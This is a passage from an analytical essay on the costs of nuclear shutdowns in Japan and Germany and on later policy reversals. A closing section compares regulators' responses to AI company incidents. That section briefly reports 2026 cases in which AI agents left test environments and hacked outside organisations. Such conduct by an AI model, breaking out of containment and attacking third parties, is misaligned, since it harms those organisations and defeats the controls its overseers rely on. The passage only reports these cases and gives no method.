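The standard error of the price effect is about 35% of the estimate. If the death count is equally uncertain, the 95% range for the 21 cities is about 400 to 2,200. The count also includes deaths from the whole increase in electricity prices, although world oil prices were high in those years and electricity prices rose 14% even in Okinawa, which had no reactors. If electricity prices would have risen 14% everywhere without the nuclear halt, the halt explains only about 24 percentage points of the Tokyo region's 38% increase.

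Sapporo, the only Hokkaido city in the sample, is another difficulty. It is below freezing 23% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the Tokyo region's cities, so its 1.9 million people account for about 60% of the sample's exposure to freezing hours. But many homes there heat with kerosene or gas, so electricity prices should matter less. Leaving Hokkaido out makes the estimated price effect larger, which is reassuring, but also nearly doubles its standard error. The count could instead be too low, because it leaves out any deaths from the pollution that the replacement fuel caused.

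*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 draft paper, concluded in its abstract that ending nuclear production had "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself". The published version dropped that sentence from the abstract but kept the comparison in the body. *Can the global nuclear renaissance survive a big accident*, an article from the American think tank AEI, still quotes the draft's wording.

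Whether the halt caused more deaths than the accident depends on the national extrapolation. Neidell and colleagues cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015. Together these slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths the halt is estimated to have caused in the 21 cities. A halt in 2012 could not have prevented an accident in 2011, so the deaths from the halt should be weighed against the risk of another accident, which the Japanese study did not estimate.

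### Coal power in Germany

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) compared what happened in Germany, which closed ten reactors between 2011 and 2017, with an estimate of what would have happened if those reactors had kept running.

To build the estimate, they used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the features of each power plant to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They then ran it with and without the closed reactors' output. Hourly records for individual plants began only in 2015, so they also had to predict each plant's output for earlier years. As a check, they compared predicted output with readings from nearby pollution monitors and found much the same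 relationship as with actual output.

The closures removed an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 TWh of this, extra net imports 10.2 TWh and gas plants 8.3 TWh. Wholesale prices rose by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 3.9%.

| Yearly effect of the closures | Value |
|---|---|
| Higher operating and import costs | $1.6 billion |
| 36.3 million tonnes of extra CO₂, at $50 a tonne | $1.8 billion |
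| About 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution, at $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
| Extra illness | $0.2 billion |
| Avoided costs of nuclear waste and accidents | −$0.2 billion |
| Total, after rounding | $12.2 billion |

Deaths make up over 70% of the total, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers counted and valued them. The $7.9 million assigned to each death is a "value of statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Using an OECD figure of about $3 million instead lowers the total to $6.4 billion. Using pollution monitors to estimate deaths, and counting only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, lowers the value of the deaths from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion.

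Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the version they published in 2022. The earlier estimate of $12.2 billion was about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates, well above the new range. The new figures are closer to the draft's estimates under more cautious assumptions. Coal still caused most of the damage. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that the effects lasted through 2019, the final year of the extended data.

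### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates for Germany differ even more. The 2025 preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* finds that without the phase-out, the country could have avoided 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases and 5,800 deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives 730 million tonnes and 19,200 deaths for 2011 to 2023. The updated edition (2026) raises these to 950 million tonnes and 24,000 deaths by March 2026.

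WePlanet's figures are so high partly because the campaign group assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues found that imports and gas together replaced about a third. WePlanet's figures have still entered the political debate. When a former finance minister said in 2026 that the phase-out had done no harm, Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) cited WePlanet's estimate of 19,200 deaths in response.

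*Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) reaches a very different result. It compares Germany with a synthetic control built from other countries. Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the control's at first, but the gap had closed by 2023 as German renewable power grew faster. *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown* (Renuart and Li) uses the same method and finds that Germany's nitrogen oxide emissions fell 7% between 2010 and 2015, but would have fallen 14% without the closures.

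A synthetic control measures the combined effect of everything Germany did differently from its neighbours, including its generous subsidies for wind and solar power. If Germany would have paid those subsidies anyway, it would have been well ahead of the other countries by 2023 had it kept its reactors running, so the closures were still holding it back. WePlanet assumes that the closures did nothing to speed up renewables. The closures probably had some effect, since the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after the phase-out decision. Jarvis and colleagues estimated in their draft that this change reduced the yearly cost by only $1.8 billion.

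Germany managed without nuclear power in the first year after its last reactors closed. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2024) notes record renewable output, lower prices and the lowest coal use in 60 years, and Fraunhofer ISE (2024), a solar research institute, concludes that renewables replaced the nuclear electricity. But neither report accounts for the additional coal and gas that new wind and solar plants could have displaced if the reactors had kept running.

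### How likely an accident would have to be

The closures pay for themselves if the expected cost of the accidents they prevent is at least as large as their own cost. The break-even probability is therefore

p = yearly cost of the closures × years / cost of an accident

In their draft, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the closures would reduce nuclear output for 21 years, until 2032. They took $750 billion, the top of a Japanese research centre's range for Fukushima, as the cost of an accident. At a cost of $12 billion a year, the closures would break even only if the chance of such an accident in Germany over those years were about one in three.

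The published costs of €3 billion to €8 billion a year total €63 billion to €168 billion over 21 years. Since $750 billion is about €660 billion, this lowers the break-even probability, p, to between 10% and 25%. About ten reactors were closed at any time in the years studied, so 21 years represent roughly 210 years of reactor operation. The table compares the break-even rates with estimates of the actual risk.

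| Basis | One accident per | Chance over 210 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even at €8 billion a year | 820 reactor-years | 25% |
| Break-even at €3 billion a year | 2,200 reactor-years | 10% |
| Every past core melt, at Rose and Sweeting's rate | 3,704 reactor-years | 6% |
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only, in 14,400 reactor-years | 7,200 reactor-years | 3% |
| Statistical estimate for accidents of Fukushima's size or larger | 38,000 to 95,000 reactor-years | 0.2% to 0.6% |

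Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, in a study cited by Jarvis and colleagues, estimated a 50% chance of another accident on that scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. The last row is converted from that estimate.

None of the estimates reaches break-even. The closest one assumes that every core melt is as bad as Fukushima, although the one at Three Mile Island released little radiation. An accident near Hamburg or Stuttgart could cost more than Fukushima did, since much of Fukushima's fallout blew out to sea. But for the closures to break even, such an accident would have to cost about €2.2 trillion, even at the historical rate for Chernobyl and Fukushima and with the lowest estimate of what the closures cost. At the higher rate in the last row, it would have to cost over €11 trillion, around four times Germany's economic output in 2011.

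The yearly costs leave out investment. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping all 17 reactors running longer would have required about €8.5 billion of upgrades. But they calculate that the extra coal and gas plants needed without the reactors would cost between $8 billion and $28 billion, so including investment probably makes the closures look slightly worse.

### The case that Germany and Japan did not overreact

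Defenders of the closures can argue that the table relies on figures the accident discredited. Safety studies had predicted far fewer core melts than have occurred, and two major accidents are too few to estimate how often they happen. A cautious government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to rule out a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance.

This argument casts some doubt on the last row of the table, where a tenfold error would raise the risk to between 2% and 6%. That is still below break-even. Jarvis and colleagues also concluded that only extreme risk aversion could justify the closures. They suspect that people notice a possible reactor accident more easily than deaths from coal smoke, because nobody can trace a particular death to a particular chimney.

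Scientists also disagree about how many people air pollution kills, but the coal plants certainly ran and polluted the air. A government that wants to avoid rare disasters has to decide how many near-certain deaths from pollution it will accept to do so.

The accident also exposed failures of oversight that could affect reactors of any design. This is a strong argument for the shutdowns in Japan, where the discredited regulator had also approved the PWRs. It hardly applies to Germany, which had different regulators.

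The closures would have caused fewer deaths in a country with little coal power. Some critics therefore blame the harm on energy policy as much as on the loss of reactors, arguing that Germany could have restricted coal, required cleaner chimneys or built wind farms faster. But the government knew in 2011 which power stations would replace the reactors, and any measure that would have reduced coal burning after the closures could have reduced it further with the reactors still running.

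That reply is weaker if keeping the reactors open would have slowed the growth of wind and solar power. *Evaluating nuclear power's suitability for climate change mitigation* (Präger, Breyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that reactors get in the way of renewables. But the cost estimate with extra renewables suggests that the slowdown would have to be several times larger than the change in Germany's target to cancel the cost of the closures.

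A better defence is that Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The cost estimates assume that the reactors would have run for many more years, as the law of December 2010 allowed. Compared with the 2002 phase-out, the 2011 law gave up only 81 to 88 TWh in total, less than two years of the loss that Jarvis and colleagues measured. By that standard, the reaction to Fukushima itself added little to the cost, most of which came from the 2002 decision. The deaths from coal smoke are just as real, but they are evidence against the phase-out as a whole more than against what Merkel did in 2011.

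On balance, Germany's permanent closures look like a costly mistake. The accident risk would justify them only if several of the estimates were wrong, all in the same direction.

### Pausing and closing

A temporary shutdown costs less than a permanent one. At the published yearly cost, three months without the reactors would come to very roughly €0.75 billion to €2 billion. *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out* (Kunz and Weigt, 2014) examined the plants stopped by the March 2011 moratorium and found only modest effects on prices and fossil generation.

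Even so, the accident risk avoided during a temporary shutdown is rarely worth what the shutdown costs. Stopping eight reactors for three months avoids two reactor-years of operation, and at the historical rate of accidents like Chernobyl and Fukushima, the avoided risk is worth about €0.2 billion. The main benefit has to be information. If an inspection might reveal a defect serious enough to keep a reactor off, waiting a few months for the result can be worth the money. But the German safety review and the European stress tests both covered reactors that were still running, so these reviews did not require a shutdown.

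Japan had better reasons to pause, since it had to replace its regulator and write new rules, but the halt had no end date. Power companies began paying for extra fuel at once, while household electricity prices rose gradually, mainly between 2012 and 2014. A halt that ended within a year or so would therefore have avoided many of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to unaffordable heating, but no reactor restarted under the new rules until 2015.

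The cost of a shutdown can depend as much on fuel prices as on its length. Glynos and Scharf, in *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimate that running Germany's last three reactors for only three and a half more months, until April 2023, lowered average German electricity prices by almost €9 per megawatt-hour and the country's CO₂ emissions by 3.3 million tonnes. The price effect is several times what Jarvis and colleagues found for ten reactors in the 2010s, because gas was much more expensive in 2023. Unless a defect is urgent, a regulator can keep the cost down by inspecting reactors a few at a time and avoiding winter.

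## How the retreat from nuclear power weakened after 2022

The cost of the shutdowns depended largely on the price of replacement fuel, which reached record levels in 2022. By December 2026, Japan, South Korea, Belgium, Taiwan and Italy had reversed laws or policies that restricted nuclear power, and Switzerland's parliament had voted to do so. Germany had not reversed its restrictions. Returning a reactor to service is much harder than changing a law, and outside Japan the reversals have so far produced little extra electricity.

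### Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the gas that the European Union imported, and more than half of Germany's. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its state-controlled exporter, Gazprom, cut deliveries in stages, and by September it had stopped sending gas through the main pipeline to Germany. Gas on the main European exchange usually cost around €20 per megawatt-hour in the 2010s, but more than €300 in late August 2022.

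Electricity prices rose too, because the most expensive power station needed in a given hour, often a gas plant, usually sets the price for all of them. A plant that turns half the energy in its gas into electricity burns two megawatt-hours of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity it sells. When gas costs €20 per megawatt-hour, the fuel for that electricity costs €40, and when gas costs €300, it costs €600. European buyers also bid for liquefied gas that would otherwise have gone to Asia, which raised prices for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which import nearly all their fuel.

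France, normally Europe's largest exporter of electricity, could not help because more than half of its 56 reactors were off at the worst point in 2022. Some were off for ordinary maintenance, and others for checks after EDF found cracks in safety pipes at one of its newest reactors in late 2021 and then at others. The cracks were a technical problem that shut several reactors at once, in a fleet made up of a few standard PWR designs.

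### Germany's last three reactors

The 2011 law required Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, which were supplying about 6% of Germany's electricity, to close by 31 December 2022. The Greens, who held the economy ministry, wanted to keep two of them in reserve for the winter, while the Free Democrats wanted all three to run until 2024. On 17 October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering that all three be allowed to run until 15 April 2023. Parliament passed the amendment on 11 November. It allowed the owners to use only the fuel they already had, which made a longer extension harder. All three reactors closed on 15 April.

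Friedrich Merz, chancellor since May 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake, but his coalition agreement with the Social Democrats does not provide for a return to nuclear power. The largest opposition party, the AfD, proposed a restart in March 2026. That June, a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that the recently closed plants could technically run again, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They asked the government to stop the dismantling and amend the Atomic Energy Act, but conceded that the plants' owners had no interest in running them under current rules.

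The managers relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could return to service. Only nine of Germany's reactors closed after 2011, so at least five of the 14 must have been shut for 15 years or more. The study's conclusion is more believable for the last few reactors to close.

Some German politicians would rather build small modular reactors, which would be assembled largely from factory-made parts. But specialists in the economy ministry apparently doubt that they are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). As of December 2026, German law still bans new power reactors and provides no right to restart closed ones.

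### Belgium

Belgium reacted fastest to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 its government had confirmed that all seven of its reactors would close by 2025, but gave itself until March to reconsider the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3. On 18 March 2022, three weeks after the invasion, it decided that both should run until 2035, and a Green energy minister carried out the decision.

The owner, Engie, had been preparing to close the two reactors and negotiated hard. Under a deal signed in December 2023, the state took a half share in both, and Engie paid it €15 billion to assume responsibility for the company's nuclear waste. In May 2025, under a new government without the Greens, parliament voted 102 to 8 to repeal the 2003 phase-out law, including its ban on new reactors.

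The other five reactors closed anyway, between September 2022 and November 2025. Two of them, Tihange 1 and Doel 2, closed months after the repeal. Engie had planned their closure for years and did not want to keep operating them.

### Japan

Japan's government had supported restarts since 2014, but until 2022 it avoided the question of new reactors. In its energy plan of October 2021, it still promised to depend on nuclear power as little as possible. On 24 August 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked officials to study both new reactors and longer lives for old ones. The cabinet adopted the policy in February 2023, and parliament passed a law on 31 May.

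The rules written after Fukushima had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years. The new law keeps the 60-year total but lets owners add back time that a reactor spent idle because of safety reviews or court orders. A reactor that started in 1985 and lost twelve years could run until 2057 instead of 2045. The law also requires the NRA to check each reactor for ageing after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. The new limit took effect in June 2025.

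The NRA's five commissioners approved the change four to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, pointed out that no new scientific finding justified it, and that longer safety reviews could let reactors run to a greater age. His objection is fair, because cables, seals and concrete keep ageing while a reactor is off, even though neutrons stop weakening its steel vessel. An owner who prolonged a review by submitting poor data could also gain extra years of operation.

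In February 2025 Japan's government dropped its promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power and set a target of about 20% of electricity in 2040. Kansai Electric has resumed surveys for a possible new reactor at Mihama, but other utilities have responded cautiously to the government's wish to replace old reactors, according to *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung* (Ziegler, 2026).

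### South Korea

Yoon Suk-yeol won the South Korean presidency on 9 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in July his government formally ended Moon Jae-in's phase-out. It revived two PWRs that Moon had stopped, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, and both are now under construction. Yoon had criticized the phase-out since 2021, so the war can hardly explain his policy. In January 2026, President Lee Jae-myung, who comes from Moon's party, kept the existing plan for two more large reactors.

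### Taiwan

Taiwan kept closing reactors throughout the energy crisis. The last one, Maanshan 2, stopped in May 2025 when its 40-year licence ran out. Days earlier, the opposition parties, which hold a majority in the legislature, had changed the law so that owners could apply for another 20 years.

Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). In August 2025 voters backed restarting Maanshan by almost three to one, but the referendum failed because the yes votes came to 21.7% of the electorate, short of the 25% required by law. In March 2026 President William Lai nevertheless announced plans to restart Maanshan, which has two PWRs, and Kuosheng, which has two BWRs. The plans exclude Chinshan, the first plant to close, whose reactors had the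 same containment design as Fukushima's.

The regulator finished reviewing the Maanshan restart plan in September. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the plant still needs safety inspections, as well as assessments of ageing and earthquake risk that the regulator must verify on site. The economics minister has named 2028 as the earliest date for a restart. Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) reports that the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, demanded that Lai apologise for the phase-out.

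On 28 November 2026 Taiwan voted again, this time on whether to use nuclear power and abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. About 7.4 million people voted yes, well above the threshold of 5 million, and 4.6 million voted no, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The result does not repeal the phase-out provisions or authorise any reactor to start. The cabinet said it respected the vote and would keep expanding renewable energy.

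### Italy and Switzerland

Italy and Switzerland have changed their laws on new reactors, but neither has a reactor on order. The Italian Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law on 23 September 2026 by 81 votes to 51, after the lower house had passed it in June. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law only sets out principles. It does not authorise any plant or choose a site, and the government has 12 months to write the rules on licensing, waste and dismantling.

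Italy's energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, expects the first plants in 2033 or 2034, according to LaPresse's *Nucleare, via libera definitivo al ddl delega* (2026). That looks optimistic. The government wants small modular reactors, and Zampano's *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a 300-megawatt reactor, or €10 million to €20 million per megawatt. Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish reactor that did so much damage to Areva, cost roughly €7 million per megawatt. Italy also has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants.

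In Switzerland, campaigners began collecting signatures in 2022 for an initiative called "Stop Blackouts". The government opposed it but offered a counter-proposal in August 2024 that would lift the 2017 ban on new reactors. Parliament accepted the counter-proposal on 18 June 2026 (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026), and the campaigners conditionally withdrew their initiative. Opponents then filed about 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, which required 50,000 (Helfenberger, *Referendum gegen neue AKW steht*, 2026). The vote is on 28 February 2027, so the ban remains in force for now.

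The opponents' alliance, Nein zu neuen AKW, argues in *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026) that a new reactor could not deliver electricity for at least 20 years and that taxpayers or electricity customers would have to pay for it. It also quotes the head of production at BKW, the company that closed the Mühleberg plant, who thinks new Swiss reactors are unrealistic under present conditions. Swiss owners have been more interested in running their old reactors for longer. In 2011 the government wanted Beznau 1 to close in 2019, after 50 years, but its owner now plans to run it until 2033.

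### What the oil crisis of 2026 added

In 2026 the conflict between Iran and the United States closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. GZERO Media (2026) reported in April that dozens of countries were turning to nuclear power to help replace the lost supply. Several in Asia and Africa wanted to increase output from existing plants immediately and speed up progress on new ones.

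This crisis hit Taiwan hard because much of its gas came from Qatar through the strait. According to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026), its state utility had spent over NT$70 billion (about US$2.15 billion) more on gas by the end of August than it would have at prewar prices. By then, business groups were asking the government to speed up the restarts. The crisis probably made it easier for Lai to abandon the old policy and for the November referendum to pass, but the process had already started. The law on licence renewal dated from the year before, and the economics ministry had already judged two plants fit to restart.

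The Italian and Swiss bills also predate the crisis by a year or more. In Germany, the crisis has led to letters and appeals but no change in the law. An oil and gas shortage strengthens the case for existing reactors far more than the case for new ones, because it may well end before a new reactor could be built.

### Did 2022 cause the reversals?

Several governments had begun to change course before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. President Emmanuel Macron announced in November 2021 that France would build reactors again, and on 10 February 2022 he proposed six and said that no more existing reactors should close except for safety reasons. The Dutch coalition agreement of December 2021 included two new nuclear plants. Taiwanese voters repealed the 2025 legal deadline for ending nuclear power in November 2018, although the government went on closing reactors as their licences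 expired. Japan's regulator first approved running reactors beyond 40 years in 2016.

Climate policy was one reason for this earlier shift. Another was the price of gas in Europe, which rose several-fold during 2021 as demand recovered from the pandemic and Russian supplies ran low.

Belgium and Japan are the best evidence that the war in Ukraine changed nuclear policy. Both governments had restated their old policy in late 2021 and dropped it within a year, and their leaders gave energy security as a reason. Germany's short extension of its last reactors would not have happened without the war either. In South Korea and France, the war mostly gave politicians another argument for a decision they had already made. Taiwan and Germany closed their last reactors after the invasion, so expensive gas alone was not enough to stop a phase-out.

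Elections also explain some of the shift. The new policies in South Korea and Italy, and the Belgian repeal, came from governments that had replaced ones less favourable to nuclear power. Pro-nuclear parties used the gas shortage to promote reactors they had wanted for years, much as anti-nuclear parties had used the accident in 2011 to revive a closure plan they already had. The Belgian decision of March 2022 and Lai's announcement are stronger evidence of a change in attitudes, because parties with anti-nuclear roots took part in them.

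### Which shutdowns can be undone

Paused reactors are the easiest to bring back. Japan's idle reactors still had their operating companies, most of their equipment and a legal route to restart, so Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 could restart after almost 14 years. But owners permanently closed eleven older reactors outside the two Fukushima plants, often because the required upgrades would have cost more than the remaining years of operation were worth. Owners that restarted reactors had to train operators who had never worked at a running one.

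An expired licence is harder to deal with, but a government can renew it if the plant is intact. Kori 2, a South Korean PWR, stopped in April 2023 when its licence ran out, and the regulator renewed the licence in November 2025. Maanshan's owner is attempting the same. In the United States, Palisades, a PWR in Michigan, closed for economic reasons in May 2022, and its owner removed the fuel. A new owner obtained a federal loan of about $1.5 billion, and in August 2025 the NRC allowed the plant to hold and load fuel again. In an older case, Armenia closed its two VVERs in 1989 after an earthquake, then restarted one in 1995 during a blockade that had left people with electricity for only a few hours a day.

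Dismantling makes a closure nearly final. After removing the fuel, the owner usually flushes the pipes with chemicals to reduce radiation, which does not rule out a restart. Then workers cut up the parts inside the reactor vessel, remove the steam generators and eventually cut up the vessel itself. A company can replace steam generators, as many have done at running plants, but replacing a vessel comes close to building a new reactor. At Gundremmingen, where Germany's last BWR ran until the end of 2021, the owner blew up both cooling towers in October 2025.

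Staffing also limits a German restart. Control-room operators need years of training, much of it specific to one plant, and experienced people retire or find other jobs. The former managers who wrote to Merz argue that the knowledge survives because reactors of German design still run in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina. Knowledge of the technology does survive, but a restart would still need several hundred people at each site and an owner willing to employ them.

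Because of these limits, the difficulty of a reversal depends heavily on its date. In October 2022, Scholz could have kept three complete, fully staffed reactors running for years by letting their owners order fuel. Merz would need years of repairs to restart the same three.

### Compared with the years after Chernobyl

| Place | Main reversal | Years after March 2011 | Position in December 2026 |
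|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Energy plan of 2014, new-build and lifetime law of 2023 | 3 and 12 | Fifteen reactors restarted, no new one begun |
| South Korea | Government policy of July 2022 | 11 | Two revived reactors under construction |
| Belgium | Decision of March 2022, repeal of May 2025 | 11 and 14 | Two of seven reactors left |
| Taiwan | Licence law of May 2025 | 14 | None running, restart possible from 2028 |
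| Switzerland | Act of June 2026, not yet in force | 15 | Four old reactors left, no new one planned |
| Italy | Law of September 2026 | 15 | No reactors |
| Germany | None | – | No reactors |

These intervals mostly show how long governments took to change their minds, so they cannot be compared directly with the longer ones, of ten to thirty years, that researchers have reported for Chernobyl. Csereklyei measured how long countries took to begin building reactors again, which ranged from 9 years in China to more than 23 in several Western countries. Of the seven countries in the table, only South Korea has begun a reactor since its reversal, and it had never stopped building altogether. Judged by new construction, recovery from Fukushima has so far been no faster than recovery from Chernobyl. The accident is only part of the reason, however, because several of these countries had begun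 no reactors for decades before 2011.

Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Fukushima stopped its first attempt to return. If it returns to nuclear power on the date the minister gave, it will have gone more than 40 years without a working power reactor.

### Countries that have not turned back

Austria has banned nuclear power since 1978 and has shown no sign of reversing the ban. Lithuania closed its two reactors in 2004 and 2009 and has no firm plan to replace them. The European Union made closing them a condition of membership because they were RBMKs, the same design as Chernobyl's. Foreign governments have insisted on closing reactors for this reason in only a few cases.

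Spain still officially plans to close its seven reactors, six PWRs and a BWR, between 2027 and 2035. The schedule comes from a 2019 agreement with the owners, and Pedro Sánchez's government confirmed it in December 2023, after the worst of the gas crisis. Sánchez has since lost the 2026 election, and his expected successor, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, has promised to halt the closures. The first is not due until 2027, so he can still do this while all seven reactors work.

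## When one AI company's incident brings action against others

Since 2023 regulators have responded to several incidents at companies that make artificial intelligence (AI), and the test applied to reactors also works for these cases. A response counts as policy contagion if it reached companies that had no incident of their own. Whether it stopped anything and whether the measure was already in preparation are separate questions.

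### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

The Garante mentioned the leak, but most of its objections were unrelated. It thought OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not informed the people whose data it used and did not check users' ages. It had issued a similar order against Replika, a companion chatbot, in early February, before the leak. The leak therefore probably affected the date of the ChatGPT order more than the decision to act.

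The objection about training data could have applied to almost any chatbot, but the order covered only ChatGPT. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. The case led to more action against ChatGPT in other countries than against other companies. On 13 April Spain's authority opened an investigation, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The task force exchanged information and published preliminary views in May 2024, but it did not halt any service.

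Google may also have been affected. It postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard from June to July 2023 because the Irish authority wanted more information about privacy, though the authority might have asked for this anyway. OpenAI had already restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it there, with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age check.

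### Chatbots and teenagers

Two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, died by suicide in February 2024 and April 2025 after long conversations with chatbots. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children. The companies were Character.AI, OpenAI, Google's owner Alphabet, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, Snap and xAI. Nobody had publicly linked a death to the chatbots of Snap or xAI, so the inquiry reached companies without a comparable incident. However, the companies only had to answer questions and could keep offering their chatbots, because the FTC was using a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking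 the law.

The FTC also had separate reasons to look at several of these companies. In January 2025 it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, and in August a news report revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. The lawsuit by Raine's parents may have hastened an inquiry that was likely anyway.

The biggest restriction that autumn was voluntary: in November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18. But Character.AI had had incidents of its own. A Californian law signed in October is a better example of one company's incident affecting others, because it applies to every operator of a companion chatbot. Among other things, operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. A state senator had introduced the bill in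 January 2025, after Setzer's death but before Raine's.

### Cruise and Waymo

In California, by contrast, a regulator stopped one driverless car company completely and left its main rival alone. In 2023 Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Alphabet, were both carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres.

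On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators.

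Waymo kept operating throughout. In March 2024, less than five months after the suspension, another California regulator allowed it to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco.

The suspension was clearly a response to the crash, since regulators had approved an expansion of both services in August 2023. It applied only to Cruise for at least two reasons. Each company held its own permits, so the DMV could suspend one company's without affecting the other's. The complaint about the video also concerned Cruise's honesty, which had little bearing on Waymo. Germany's age criterion for reactors, by contrast, applied regardless of how each owner had behaved. The Cruise case doesn't show what the DMV would have done if it had suspected a fault common to all driverless cars.

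### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, then reported that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), a Google model had also hacked three companies in May, and a Meta model had hacked one.

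Four of the leading AI companies had incidents, so few had avoided one. The companies used similar technology, and the same outside firm, Irregular, had run tests for Google, Meta and Anthropic. A regulator that heard about one incident therefore had good reason to question the other companies.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Companies | Consequence of not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | White House accord on safety controls | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | None, as it is voluntary |
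| 9 October | White House demand to report and remedy incidents | All AI companies | None announced |
| 14 October | FTC subpoenas for documents | OpenAI, Anthropic | Court enforcement |
| Reported 14 October | EU requests for information | OpenAI, Anthropic | Possible fines |
| December at the earliest | Formal EU investigations | OpenAI, Anthropic | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

### Subpoenas and demands for testimony

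The FTC's investigation became public at the end of September (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The FTC issued subpoenas on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Curi's source said the FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. By the end of the month, the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

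The FTC's investigation may reach companies that had no incident. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) notes that an FTC spokesperson had earlier said it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC did not name the others, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were bystanders or companies such as Google and Meta.

It is also unclear how far the incidents caused the investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its start to the summer, which is consistent with the July disclosures prompting it but does not prove that they did. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI's treatment of consumers in 2023, and its interest in marketing and privacy covers much more than escaped agents. However, the disclosures are the simplest explanation for the requests about security incidents.

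### The EU's planned investigations

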